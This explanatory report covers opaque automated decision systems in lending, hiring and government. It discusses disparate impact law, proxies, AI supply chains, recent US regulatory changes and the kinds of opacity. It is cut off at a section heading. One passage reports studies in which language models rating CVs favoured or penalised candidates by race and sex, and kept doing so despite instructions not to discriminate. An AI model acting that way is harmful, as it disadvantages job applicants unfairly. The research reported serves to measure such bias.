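# Opaque AI systems, accountability and the case for documentation

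## Automated decisions and the people involved in them

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps staff make, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose job application goes forward, or which benefit claim needs a second look. Older systems followed rules that someone had written, for example to refuse anyone with an unpaid court judgment. Many current ones use a model, a procedure that a computer derives from data and that turns the facts of a case into a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Nobody writes out the model's rules, and often nobody can follow them. Outsiders may not even know that a model exists. "Opacity" means anything that keeps people from knowing or understanding how a system reaches its outputs.

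Such systems are now common in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 54% of the financial firms answering its survey were at least piloting AI for credit risk and underwriting. *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (European Banking Authority, 2025) found that 92% of EU banks had deployed AI. It listed credit scoring among the uses but did not say how many banks used AI for it.

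Hiring is less automated. SHRM, a US association of human-resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 people in the field in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% said their HR department had adopted AI, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among those at the largest employers, 60% said their HR department had adopted AI. The common recruiting uses that SHRM lists are writing job advertisements, screening and matching CVs, and scheduling interviews, and only some of these involve judging applicants.

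US federal agencies, 41 in all, listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, five times the 2023 total, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Brookings, a US think tank. The White House Office of Management and Budget compiles the list. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 entries, about half, that had reached a pilot or full deployment. Many are for routine office work, but agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning roughly that the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's entries support benefits processing and services to the public.

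### How a lender builds and uses a model

Take an invented lender that makes personal loans of about $8,000 and wants a model to help decide who gets one. (All its figures are invented too.)

The lender has to begin by choosing what to predict. It wants "good customers", but a computer can search only for something measurable. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that employers looking for "good" staff have the same problem, because reasonable people will define the word differently and each definition can disadvantage particular groups more or less. The measurable outcome the lender chooses is called the target variable. It might be falling ninety days behind within two years, or losing the lender money. This lender chooses the first and calls it default. A borrower who is always late but always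 pays in the end therefore counts as a default, even though late fees may make that borrower very profitable.

Next the lender collects training data, the examples from which the computer will derive the model. It has records of 100,000 past loans, of which 8,000 ended in default. These records are incomplete because they show no outcome for anyone the lender turned down, and who is in them depends on the habits of earlier loan officers.

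The lender then picks features, the pieces of information about each applicant that the model takes as inputs, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and missed payments. It could also include the applicant's postcode or the time of the application. More features may make the predictions more accurate, but some can stand in for race or sex, which is one way a model can discriminate without anyone intending it.

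The lender's analysts now split the file. A learning program uses 80,000 of the loans to adjust the model until its estimates of default are as close as possible to what happened. A simple model is a list of weights, such as a number of points for each missed payment, which a loan officer could check by hand. A complex one may consist of hundreds of branching rules whose results the computer adds together. Either way, the output is an estimated probability that the applicant will default. The analysts then test the model on the other 20,000 loans, which the program has not used, by comparing its estimates with the known outcomes.

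To turn a probability of default into a decision, the lender must set a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns $600 and a default costs $5,400. Lending to someone whose probability of default is *p* then earns, on average, 600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p* dollars, which is above zero only when *p* is below 600/6,000, or 10%. On the 20,000 test loans, a 10% cut-off would have turned away 4,000 borrowers, of whom 900 defaulted and 3,100 repaid. The lender's profit on the test loans would have risen from $2.4 million to $5.4 million. The cut-off is plainly right for the lender, but it is a mistake for the 3,100 borrowers who repaid. Once the model is in use, nobody can count such mistakes directly, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.

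Last, the lender decides what its staff may do with the score. On paper, a loan officer can override it. If an applicant scores 12% but the officer sees that all her missed payments fall in the three months she spent in hospital, the officer can still approve the loan. But an officer with forty files to clear may simply accept whatever the screen shows, so that the score in effect determines the outcome.

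The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, concluded in *Recruitment rewired* (2026) that many employers with automated recruitment probably let systems make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. More than 30 employers volunteered evidence. The law firm Wiggin notes in its summary that some employers wrongly believe their tools only support decisions.

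US agencies have to make a similar distinction when they decide whether an AI use is "high-impact". The FedScoop news report *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026) counts 110 uses that agencies first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Many agencies said this was because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's policies on government AI, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to determine whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

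### What each party can see

The organisation that builds a model is its developer, and the one that uses it to make decisions is the deployer. The invented lender is both, so it is better placed than anyone else to understand the system. Its analysts know which features they dropped, which definitions of default they considered and how the model performed in testing. Its loan officers know how often they override the score, but the two groups may never share what they know.

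Many deployers buy their systems rather than build them. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed how they were developed. A lender that bought its credit model would still see the scores and repayments, but its knowledge of the training data would be limited to what the vendor chose to share.

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She sees the form she filled in and the letter she gets back. She may never learn that a model scored her, let alone that her score was 12% against a cut-off of 10%. Because she sees only her own case, she cannot tell whether a refusal is bad luck or part of a pattern. Job applicants are often in the same position, and the ICO told employers that they must do more to inform candidates about automated decisions.

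Overseers can hold the lender to account, which means making it explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences, or they can give others the evidence to do so. A regulator can usually demand files from a firm it supervises. A court sees what the two sides present. Journalists and researchers mostly depend on published material and what they can gather from outside, which may be very little. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) searched public sources for basic facts about 54 systems that had figured in reported AI incidents. They could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them. The other 25 met, on average, 2 of 10 criteria for openness about training data. The researchers did not contact the companies, so the result measures what a careful outsider could find at the time.

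### When another company built the model

Suppose the lender now adds an assistant that reads applicants' bank statements and covering letters and rates how steady their income looks. The credit model uses this rating as one more feature. The lender bought the assistant from a software vendor, which built it on a third company's large language model. Large language models are the best-known kind of general-purpose model, one that companies can adapt to many tasks.

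In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on outside models. The EBA found that 55% of the banks it surveyed used general-purpose or "agentic" AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) in processes that involve consumers. Its most common examples are fraud detection and help for call-centre staff, rather than credit decisions.

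An analyst could read a fair sample of the lender's 100,000 loan records. A general-purpose model's training data are far too large for that, and it can be hard even to find out whether a given product was trained on a particular dataset. In December 2023, LAION-5B, a vast public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, was found to contain more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material. According to Worth and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who investigated said that poor transparency made it difficult to tell which other models had used the same dataset.

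The language model's developer may never have considered loan applicants, so it may have no tests on them to share. It can also update the model for its own reasons, and the lender's income ratings may then shift even though nobody at the lender has changed anything.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe these arrangements as a graph. Each dataset or model is a point, and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone builds with it. In one of their examples, a hiring tool, one component reads scanned text, another extracts the details, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and the employer sees the final output. A company typically knows the components it builds on directly, sometimes the ones behind those, and seldom the whole graph. It can't easily work out the rest from the finished product, because adapting a model mixes the contributions together. Hopkins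 and colleagues also found, in theory and in experiments, that explanations become less faithful as the chain grows longer and wider. If the lender's applicant asks why her income counted as unsteady, the explanation has to come through the vendor from a model that neither the vendor nor the lender built, and it may be wrong when it reaches her.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that companies see little of the chain beyond their own contractual partners, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues named the *accountability horizon*. Standing instructions to the language model can lie past this horizon. Each company in the chain can add its own, and according to *Position is Power* (2025), deployers and users will often be unaware of what the others have added. If the vendor had told the model to treat irregular pay as a warning sign, the lender would notice, at most, that seasonal workers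 get low ratings.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers keep such knowledge to themselves most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that sometimes they do not know they have created a risk. The parties also disagree about who should be responsible for the result. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case.

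### Transparency, explanation, documentation and audit

People who want to open up such systems ask for several different things, often under one name. Transparency means that information about a system is available to people outside the team that built it. The lender becomes more transparent if it states on its website that a model scores applicants and lists the features the model uses, whether or not anyone reads the page. An explanation describes how a model works or why it produced a particular output. The applicant gets one if the lender tells her that her missed payments raised her estimated risk from 7% to 12%.

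Documentation is a written record of how people made and tested the data, model or system, and what they meant it for. The lender's file might record why it defined default as it did, which features it tried and dropped, and that its cut-off would have refused 3,100 borrowers who repaid. Nobody could recover most of that from the finished model. In an audit, someone other than the team that built the system examines it or its developer against stated criteria. An auditor might rerun the model on the test loans to see whether it wrongly refuses women more often than men.

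An agency can keep a complete record of its AI uses without publishing it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an unpublished record while preparing *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026). In 2024 the Small Business Administration had an internal list of 21 uses of AI, at various stages of adoption. It had announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by that December, but its first public inventory did not appear until March 2026. Officials could not tell the auditors why the agency had missed the deadline, because nobody had documented the key decisions and the staff responsible had left.

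Brookings found that the published entries for more than 85% of high-impact federal AI uses in deployment lack some of the information about risk controls that OMB requires. The Department of Veterans Affairs explained in its 2024 entries how it managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but its 2025 entries give less detail. Outsiders can't tell from the published entries whether the department is still taking the same care. Friedler told FedScoop that it might be, but that the omission left her with a lot less confidence.

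The hypothetical lender could also keep a candid file and publish a less detailed one, or keep no file at all. Whether written records can make opaque systems accountable therefore depends on what developers and deployers write down, how much of it reaches the applicant or someone acting for her, and what they can do with it.

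## How a model can discriminate without intent

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, as when a lender turns applicants away because they are Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A lender's model can have a disparate impact even if it contains no data on race and everyone who worked on it wanted it to be fair.

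*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) explains how a model can discriminate without intent. The essay, published in the *California Law Review* in 2016, is about "data mining", then the usual name for deriving rules from large datasets, and most of its examples come from hiring. Barocas and Selbst did not want employers to give up data mining. In their 2015 testimony to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, they said that it could leave less room for individual bias. But they called it "dangerously naïve" to expect that to happen automatically, and they went through how a model is made, step by step, to show what could go wrong.

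### Choosing what to predict

An employer that wants "good" salespeople might look for those who sell the most or those who stay the longest. If women at the firm have tended to leave sooner, say because it offers no parental leave, a model that predicts length of stay will rank women lower, regardless of how much they sell. Barocas and Selbst argue that because choosing a target variable is a judgement, developers can and must consider its likely effect on protected groups from the start. Developers can also try several definitions that would serve the employer about equally well.

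The best-known real case came from medicine a few years later. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined commercial software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The developer had chosen the next year's medical costs as the target variable for the model, which had no data on race. Costs are easy to measure, and sick people generally cost more to treat.

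The researchers obtained scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and compared the health of patients with the same score. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients (4.8 on average, against 3.8). Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to get extra help, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those automatically put forward, instead of 17.7%.

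Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers and the software's developer also tried a target that combined health and cost, which removed 84% of the bias. Someone who checked only whether the original software predicted costs accurately would have found nothing wrong with it.

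### What the training data contain

A model learns from its training examples as if they were correct. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can learn to reject such graduates too. If managers have rated disabled staff lower for equally good work, the model will predict worse performance from similar applicants. The essay also describes a real case at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which built a program to sort applicants based on its own earlier admissions decisions. Those decisions had disfavoured women and ethnic minorities, and the program continued to disfavour them.

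The prejudice can come from people who have nothing to do with the company. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google searches for names associated with African Americans brought up more advertisements for criminal background checks. Earlier users' searches were the likely cause. Grimmelmann (2014) writes in *Discrimination by Database*, a review of Barocas and Selbst's paper, that individual acts of discrimination "dissolve into the dataset", while past discrimination pervades it.

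A model can discriminate even when it is trained on accurate records. Barocas and Selbst point out that people who face hostility at work may perform worse because of it. Their low ratings are then correct, and a model trained on those ratings will score similar applicants lower as a result of that hostility.

The training examples may also fail to represent the people the model will assess. Suppose a firm employs few older people, and those who excel have different backgrounds from the young people who excel. A model trained on the firm's records will give weight to the young people's credentials and largely miss what makes the older ones good.

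The invented lender could have the same problem. Suppose 76,000 of its 80,000 training loans went to members of group A and 4,000 to members of group B. A change to the model that classifies 1% more of group A's loans correctly gains 760 correct answers. If the same change misclassifies 15% more of group B's loans, it loses only 600. Overall accuracy rises, so the change looks like an improvement unless somebody checks the groups separately. The damage can also build up, because the lender's records cover only approved loans and a later model will have even fewer examples from group B. Kim warns that such feedback can make existing inequality worse.

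### Features too coarse for some groups

A model can distinguish people only by the features it has. Barocas and Selbst give the example of college reputation, which employers rely on heavily even though it may reveal little about the skills a job requires. Members of some protected groups attend famous colleges at lower rates, so an employer that screens by reputation will overlook more of the capable people in those groups. The lender's "years in current job" has a similar flaw. A builder who moves from one contract to the next looks the same as someone who keeps getting fired, so if many members of group B work in construction, the model will rate many of the group's reliable borrowers as risky.

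More detailed data can help. Some recruitment companies had already used new sources of data to find skilled people whom others missed, and Barocas and Selbst report that these companies' tools made employers' workforces more diverse. But an employer learns an applicant's college for free, while more detailed information costs money. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that extra cost can justify assessing some groups less accurately than others.

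### Proxies

A model with a sensible target, accurate records and detailed features can still discriminate through proxies, which are features that carry information about membership in a protected group. US developers usually leave race out of a model's inputs, a practice that *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* traces to American equality law's commitment to "formal colorblindness". Leaving race out does little to prevent discrimination if another feature carries the same information.

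Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, half from each group, and the groups live mostly in different parts of the city.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| South | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The lender's model has no data on group membership and approves only northerners. It therefore approves 400 of the 500 applicants in group A, or 80%, and 100 of the 500 in group B, or 20%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.25. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US agencies have long used, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a harmful disparity. The rule was written for hiring, but the same arithmetic works for loans, and the lender's ratio is far below 0.8. Location also predicts most applicants' group. Guessing "A" for every northerner and "B" for every southerner would be right for 800 of the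 1,000.

The lender may have a good business reason. Suppose 6% of northerners and 12% of southerners default, regardless of group. With the lender's cut-off of 10%, approving northerners and refusing southerners is the profitable rule. Yet of the 400 southerners in group B whom the lender refuses, 352 would have repaid.

Removing location from a model's data would help only if nothing else in the data revealed it, and an applicant's bank statements may show where she buys her groceries. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, that predicted how soon employees would quit. One of its best predictors was the distance between home and work. Evolv recognised that distance could be a proxy for race because many American cities are racially segregated. It stopped using distance, but other companies continued to use it.

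It is hard to say who was right, because Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a feature must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. The strength of the correlation is not enough to decide. If 280 of 500 applicants in group A and 220 of 500 in group B lived in the north, guessing an applicant's group from location would be right for only 560 of the 1,000, slightly better than chance. Yet approving only northerners would produce approval rates of 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79, which is just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. A much stronger proxy might do less harm in a model that gave it little weight.

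### Deliberate masking

A prejudiced lender could do all of this on purpose. Its analysts might search bank statements for the purchases that best distinguish group B from group A, then add those purchases to the credit model as if they were related to repayment. Barocas and Selbst call this masking, and in 2015 it was the main fear among people worried about big data and discrimination.

They worried less about masking, in which an employer uses a model to hide deliberate discrimination. Most employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from a complicated and expensive disguise. Unintentional discrimination is probably far more common, and it is easier to overlook because nobody intends it. Kim adds that masking poses no particular conceptual challenge for the law, although it may be difficult to prove.

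The point about expense is weaker now, because an employer that uses a general-purpose language model can give it a discriminatory instruction in one sentence. But that sentence would be unusually plain evidence of intent if anyone found it, so Barocas and Selbst's conclusion probably still holds.

### Language models that read CVs

An employer that asks a language model to rate CVs does not choose a target variable in the usual sense or a list of features. Nobody can say which parts of the training data affect a given rating. Researchers can still test the model from outside by comparing its ratings of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name.

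In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on about 361,000 invented CVs. They randomly assigned names that suggested each candidate's race and sex. The models tended to score women higher than men with similar experience and education, and to score Black men lower. The differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. That is a small effect for one applicant, but a screening tool may repeat it across every application.

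In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found larger differences in another direction. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. It reappeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to be highly selective, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing names from the CVs would not have reliably prevented this, because models could also infer a candidate's race from the colleges listed, much as the lender's model infers group membership from location.

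The two studies reached conflicting results for Black men, and developers have since replaced the models in both. An employer cannot learn from either result how its present tool behaves. Still, the studies suggest that a tool can pass a simple test and then discriminate in use, and that it may harm a group nobody thought to check.

Biased AI recommendations can influence hiring even when a person makes the final decision, as employers often say one does. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

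### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that the ban covers neutral practices with unequal effects, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

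An employer might reject applicants because a model predicts they will quit early, and the model might rely on distance from work, the feature Evolv dropped. A rejected applicant might pass the first step by comparing the acceptance rates of Black and white applicants, if she can get the figures.

At the second step, a court would ask whether staying in the job matters to the employer, which it almost certainly does. An employer that screened for something irrelevant would lose here, so the law offers some protection against a badly chosen target. The court would then ask whether the model predicts who will stay. Courts differ on how strict to be, but Barocas and Selbst conclude that a predictive test need not be perfect. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978, an employer can validate a test by showing a statistically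 significant correlation between its results and important parts of job performance. Data mining is a search for such correlations, and Barocas and Selbst write that "Title VII would appear to bless its use" unless someone has a practical way to show that a correlation is spurious.

They sort the problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". Bad samples and coarse features mostly produce models that are not good enough. In theory the law can deal with these, because fixing the model is an obvious alternative practice. A model that uses a proxy such as distance from work can be too good. It correctly predicts that people with long commutes leave sooner, but it harms Black applicants because past discrimination helped determine where people live. This harm is hard to address under a doctrine based on whether a test predicts job performance, because the model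 does predict it.

The third step is hard to meet even when the model is bad. If managers' ratings were biased, there may be no unbiased ratings to compare them with, and the model will perform well on standard tests. A court that sees the disparity but cannot find its cause is unlikely to hold that the employer refused to adopt a better model nobody has identified. Many employers also buy their software and cannot alter it. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a much stricter standard of necessity would ensure that courts rejected faulty models. That standard would require an employer's test to measure a true minimum requirement for the job, and they expected it to "all but halt" data mining.

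They did not think better sorting was the only remedy. An employer that loses people with long commutes could offer more flexible hours, and the model's prediction that such people will leave might then stop being true.

### Adapting the law or improving the evidence

Kim accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks that Barocas and Selbst concede too much by applying the existing doctrine as courts do. That doctrine developed around tests meant to measure ability. A typing test, for example, is based on the theory that typists need to type. There may be no such theory behind a data-mined model, which can link someone's job performance to her behaviour on social media without anyone knowing why the two are correlated. Asking whether such a model is "job related", in the sense of statistically correlated with the job, is "tautological", because its makers selected it for that correlation. Kim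 wants courts to ask what the correlation means, and whether it is causal and therefore a reliable basis for predicting how people will behave.

Kim's legal argument starts from the text of Title VII, which forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of a protected characteristic. She reads this as a direct ban on what she calls classification bias, the use of schemes that sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality between protected groups. Under her approach, an employer whose model has such an effect would have to show that the model is statistically valid and makes substantive sense, and a bare correlation would not be enough. This would be of limited help to the applicant rejected for her commute, because distance from work plausibly does cause people to quit, and the employer could therefore show more than a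 correlation. Kim's proposal is strongest against nonintuitive relationships, for which nobody can offer a reason.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different part of the problem, how to prove discrimination. People accused of it may lie about why they preferred one candidate to another, or may not know. Software is easier to examine if the right material is kept. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that produced the screener from data. An investigator with access to both can find out what outcome the trainer was set to predict and which data it received. She can also change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes, a test that no employer could run on a human interviewer's decision.

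This makes it possible to trace a disparity to its source. Women may get fewer offers because the screener uses sex as an input, because the outcome it was built to predict puts them at a disadvantage, because the inputs leave out something that would favour them, or because of differences that arose before they applied. The law may treat each cause differently. Sometimes the remedy looks suspicious at first because it uses race. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, only a model with data on race can detect that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. But a major purpose of discrimination law is to prevent decisions based on race, and Kleinberg and colleagues admit that the legal result is not entirely clear.

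They also think good models could bring benefits as well as avoid harm. In earlier work on New York courts, Kleinberg and other researchers estimated that better predictions could in principle let judges jail 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained most.

Tracing this kind of discrimination to its cause depends on keeping records. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require that every component, including the training data, be stored and open to examination, and they warn that without safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect. Obermeyer's study, which shares a co-author with theirs (Sendhil Mullainathan), shows what such access allows. The researchers had the scores, the inputs and the target variable, so they could say exactly where the bias came from, which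 no patient could have done. An employer that uses a general-purpose language model cannot hand over the training data, even if it wants to cooperate, because it never had them. It is still possible to run experiments with changed names, but they reveal a disparity more readily than its cause.

Better evidence would not resolve Barocas and Selbst's main legal worry. Perfect records might prove that distance from work accounts for the whole gap between Black and white applicants and also predicts who will quit. The employer might then win more easily. Records help plaintiffs most when the model is faulty or a fairer alternative exists.

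### US law since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact theory.

For lenders, the change is now in the regulations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that in April 2026 the bureau took the position, for the first time in the rule's nearly 50 years, that the act does not authorise disparate impact claims. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According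 to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped looking for disparate impact when it supervised lenders and was concentrating on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB would therefore be unlikely to act against the invented lender, which had a ratio of 0.25 but no intent to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act.

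The Justice Department announced in June 2026 that its Office of Legal Counsel had found the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines unconstitutional. The office reasoned that employers who can be liable for unequal outcomes, whatever their intent, will feel pressure to discriminate by race to even them out. Its opinion would change each of the three steps in the employer's favour. Plaintiffs would have to show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice is reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. An alternative would count only if it were equally effective for the employer. Barocas and Selbst feared in 2016 that courts would accept accurate models. Under this opinion, a model that predicts job performance even moderately well should pass.

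The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Private lawsuits and claims under state law can continue, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Some states enforce such laws. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over a model that used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. She alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

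The EEOC has meanwhile begun to cut back its own data collection and guidance. On 21 July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports on workers' race and sex that large private employers have filed since 1966. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) says the agency has used these reports to set enforcement priorities and inform some investigations. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. In October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw what Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent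 discrimination in hiring. That description fits the *Uniform Guidelines*, which contain the four-fifths rule.

Employers now have to decide whether to keep testing their tools for unintentional bias, and according to Bloomberg Government the Justice Department's opinion makes that decision harder. A company that never compares its results by group will not learn that its ratio is 0.25. If it does compare them and then changes its model because of what it found, it may worry that the government will call the change race discrimination, but if it does nothing, it could still face a private lawsuit.

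The most closely watched private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

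In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted that a vendor could be liable as the "agent" of employers that hand screening over to it, which matters because so many employers buy such tools. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday has since argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply. At a hearing in June 2026 she called that position "odd" because it would apparently expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). The same month she refused to dismiss the discrimination claims before her (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

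That ruling does not decide whether the software discriminated. To prove that it did, the plaintiffs will have to show how it treated applicants like them, and Workday and its customers hold most of the evidence.

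## What makes an AI system opaque

Derek Mobley does not know how Workday's software treated his applications, and there could be several reasons for that. The company may be keeping its methods secret. Mobley might be unable to understand the code even if he saw it. The software might also contain a model so complicated that Workday's own engineers could not explain why it ranks one applicant above another. All three are forms of opacity, but a court order to publish everything would fix only the first.

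### Burrell's three kinds

Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between how machine learning works and how people reason. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she thought it essential to tell them apart in order to match each with a remedy. *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the legal philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, goes through the possible remedies.

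Owners keep a system secret because its workings are valuable, or because people who knew them could manipulate the results. Google has both reasons for hiding how it ranks web pages. Because this kind of opacity is deliberate, changing the laws that protect secrets can end it. Where full publication would do harm, auditors could examine the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines.

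Technical illiteracy makes AI systems opaque because most people could not read the code even if every company published it. Schools could teach more programming, and specialist journalists could explain the code to the public.

The mismatch affects experts too. Burrell described it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation across very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025). A model may draw on thousands of properties of the data and billions of examples, and no change in law or schooling will let a person think that way. The only remedy the Philosophical Disquisitions post offers is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on such a model, which is difficult once the system is in use. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), however, argues that software able to explain its outputs could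 help with both illiteracy and the mismatch, though not with secrecy, which some people do not want to end.

### Selbst and Barocas's five problems

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) split secrecy into two categories, kept the need for expertise, and separated two difficulties that earlier writers had treated as one.

A system's existence can be secret. A US government committee declared in 1973 that no system of records about people should exist in secret, yet companies still score consumers who have never heard of them, often because the companies sell to other businesses. In other cases, people know that a company scores them but not how. Trade secret law encourages companies to hide their methods, because it protects a method only if the company restricts access to it. Other systems are open to inspection, but understanding them requires specialised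 knowledge, such as the ability to read source code.

A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot follow them, even with full access and the right training. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of the relationships behind them. Selbst and Barocas deliberately chose "nonintuitive" over "counterintuitive" because a counterintuitive finding is the opposite of what people expect, whereas a nonintuitive one is something they cannot judge by intuition at all.

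A rule is nonintuitive when nobody can find a reason for it, so a rule that is only puzzling at first does not count. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell the story of a model built in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk. This puzzled the researchers until they realised that hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. The rule was dangerous, because a hospital that followed it might have sent asthmatics home, but it made sense once someone had found the reason.

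### When a model becomes inscrutable

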